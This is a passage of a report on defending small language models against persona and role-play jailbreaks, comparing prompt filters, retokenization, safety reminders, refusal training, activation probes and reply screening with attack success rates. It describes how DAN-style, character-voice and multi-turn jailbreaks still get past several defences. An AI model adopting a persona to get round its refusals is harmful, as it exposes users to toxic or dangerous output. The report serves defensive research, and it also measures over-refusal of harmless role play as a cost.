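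A defence that checks only the prompt can miss toxic replies, because an inoffensive prompt can produce an offensive reply. In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) collected 2,546 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and that tended to elicit toxic replies. They then removed every prompt that scored above 0.3 on any of Perspective API's measures, which left 630. Llama 2 7B chat, which they considered the safest model in their test, still gave unsafe replies to 129 of these, or about 20%. A persona instruction that only names a notorious person could also pass such a filter.

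### Changing the prompt

A tokenizer builds common words from smaller pieces by applying a fixed list of merges. Retokenization skips some of these merges at random (20% in Wang and colleagues' tests), so the model receives the same text in unfamiliar pieces. This lowered the ASR of most jailbreaks to about 0.2, although the ASR stayed between 0.2 and 0.6 on some weakly trained models, including the StableLM family.

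Retokenization works partly by damaging the model's understanding of the prompt. In one test, MobiLlama-1B misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant, harmless answer. Someone asking how to report identity theft might get the same useless reply. Developers considering retokenization should first measure how much worse it makes the model at ordinary tasks.

A gentler defence is a safety reminder, a sentence or two that the app adds to the system prompt and the user's message, telling the model to answer responsibly and avoid harmful content. For the model families with better safety training, reminders lowered the ASR to between 54% and 86% of its original value. A reminder can only prompt a model to use refusals it has already learned, so reminders did little for the families with weaker safety training. The ASR of MobileLLaMA rose slightly.

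Reminders can also backfire. Luong and colleagues tried a defensive system prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2. It halved the toxicity of OpenChat's replies, from 0.54 to 0.27. But with one jailbreak template, which asks for dialogue in a character's voice, it raised the toxicity of the 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 from 0.55 to 0.62. This small rise in one combination of model and template may be chance, and neither model is small by the definition used here. It is still a good reason to test a reminder with personas before deploying it. Mistral's chat service also remained vulnerable to personas despite its system prompt.

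### Training the model to refuse

Adversarial training adds no overhead when the model runs, because it happens beforehand. Wang and colleagues used a version called R2D2, which repeatedly searches for jailbreaks that work on the current model and then fine-tunes the model to refuse them. They applied it to three vulnerable models with 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the average attack success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.10.

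Protection was best against jailbreaks that resembled the training examples. The ASR of the method used in training fell to zero, and those of several similar methods fell almost as far. The two kinds of fluent rewriting still succeeded about 20% of the time. Training hardly affected a jailbreak that builds up over several turns, which had an average ASR of 43% on these three models beforehand. This is a serious gap for role play, which often runs over many turns. A model trained to refuse everything would also have an ASR of zero, and the tests included no harmless requests that could show whether this had happened.

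Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, tried to avoid excessive refusal by training a model to be a particular character. They had a large model, Qwen3-Max, describe a kind, honest and capable person, then answer about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of values as that person would. Qwen3-Max also turned these questions into everyday situations and wrote refusals to 240 harmful requests in the same voice. Fine-tuning on the answers builds the safe character into the trained model's parameters, so it needs no persona instruction afterwards.

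For comparison, they trained other copies on ordinary conversations and standard refusals to the same 240 requests. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of human-written "DAN"-style templates and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model answered in full.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, standard refusals | ASR, safe role | Harmless requests answered, standard refusals | Harmless requests answered, safe role |
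|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 76.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 53.7% | 26.2% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| LRC-4B, base | 70.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 61.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% | 26.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.2% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

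The safe role preserved more useful answers on five of the six models and worked especially well on Gemma 2 2B. The last two rows matter most to app developers, who usually start from an instruction-tuned model. In those rows, the safe role gave little or no protection against the templates. Pang and colleagues think earlier training had already given these models a settled character that was harder to replace.

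Even with the safe role, Gemma 2 2B fully answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. The mix of training data affects how often a model answers such requests. When Pang and colleagues left out the everyday situations, refusals made up a larger share of the data, and LRC-4B's average ASR across five tests fell from 18.8% to 2.6%. The share of harmless requests it fully answered also fell, from 48.8% to 25.6%. A developer can change the mix to favour one measure over the other, but neither version of LRC-4B did well on both.

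Training the model on the safe role worked much better than describing the role in a prompt. Adding the description to LRC-4B's system prompt lowered the average ASR only from 37.2% to 33.0%, whereas fine-tuning lowered it to 18.8%. The fine-tuning took less than five minutes on one high-end graphics card, so cost is unlikely to stop a developer from trying it.

Another way to train refusal is to use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In an example from *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a user presents a request for dangerous weight-loss methods as fictional medical role play. In its written steps, the model separates the fictional setting from the harmful request, and it then declines. On a phone that generates 20 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning would delay the reply by 10 seconds.

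Some evidence suggests that models retain the information needed for such refusals. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* compared activations for the same requests with and without role play. When role play turned a refusal into compliance, the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests stayed close to its usual direction while the model processed the request, with a similarity of 0.75 to 0.80. By the start of the reply, the similarity had fallen to between 0.09 and 0.14. A defence might therefore detect harmful requests from the earlier activations, which the model computes anyway. Like activation capping, this would need testing on small models.

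### Screening the reply

A reply filter, such as the Aalborg students', checks the text the model has written, so it can catch toxic output even when the persona prompt looks harmless. Llama Guard 3-1B can classify both prompts and replies, so it could screen both without taking up more memory. Wang and colleagues used it only on prompts, so their results don't show how well it would work on replies.

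The app must hold text back until the filter has checked it. If the model generated a 200-token reply at 20 tokens a second, the user would wait 10 seconds to see any text. Checking every 40 tokens would cut the first wait to about 2 seconds, but the filter would have less context and the app might have to stop a reply partway through.

Guard models may also be poor at recognising toxic language. Luong and colleagues gave the original Llama Guard 210 replies that had scored above 0.9 on at least one of Perspective's measures. It labelled only 49 unsafe, and only 68 after the researchers replaced its definitions of harm with Perspective's. Errors in Perspective's scores may explain some of the disagreement, but when the researchers read the replies, they found Llama Guard's labels questionable. Newer versions may do better. Developers should test a guard on a sample of toxic replies, because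 one that performs well on requests for dangerous instructions could still miss most insults.

A dedicated toxicity classifier can be much smaller than Llama Guard 3-1B. HateBERT, which Luong and colleagues used to find toxic replies in a collection of a million conversations, has roughly 110 million parameters, about a tenth as many. It is a version of the language model BERT retrained on about 1.5 million messages from controversial Reddit communities. A classifier of this size would fit on most phones, but it could make the same mistakes as other toxicity classifiers.

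### The cost to harmless role play

Even a low rate of false alarms can spoil a role-play app, because most of its users want nothing harmful. Suppose an app receives 10,000 persona prompts, of which 50 are attempts to get toxic text. A guard that catches half of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones would stop 25 attempts and about 500 harmless prompts. The false alarm rate could easily be higher for role play than for other requests, since jailbreak prompts closely resemble ordinary prompts for games and stories.

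Safety training can also make fiction worse without causing refusals. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portray characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral. The paper attributes this to safety training, which discourages the deceit, selfishness and cruelty that a convincing villain needs. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) describes the opposite risk. Its method makes models better at playing immoral characters, which also gives a malicious user a more effective character to exploit.

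Staying in character conflicts with refusing harmful requests, but probably not completely. A model playing a villain can threaten the hero of a story without writing abuse about a real group of people, and several larger models in the May 2026 test stayed in character while refusing harmful requests. Pang and colleagues' results for small models cover harmless requests in general, not those made to a character.

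A tester can check whether a defence also blocks harmless role-play by giving the defended model harmful and harmless requests, each with and without the persona. Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate (ASR) with a persona from 40% to 5%, but also cuts the share of harmless in-character requests that the model answers from 95% to 50%. Much of the drop in ASR then comes from the model refusing role-play in general. The tester also has to decide what counts as harmless. A game studio that wants a pirate character who swears needs a filter that allows profanity and blocks hate speech, while a company making a homework helper may want to block both.
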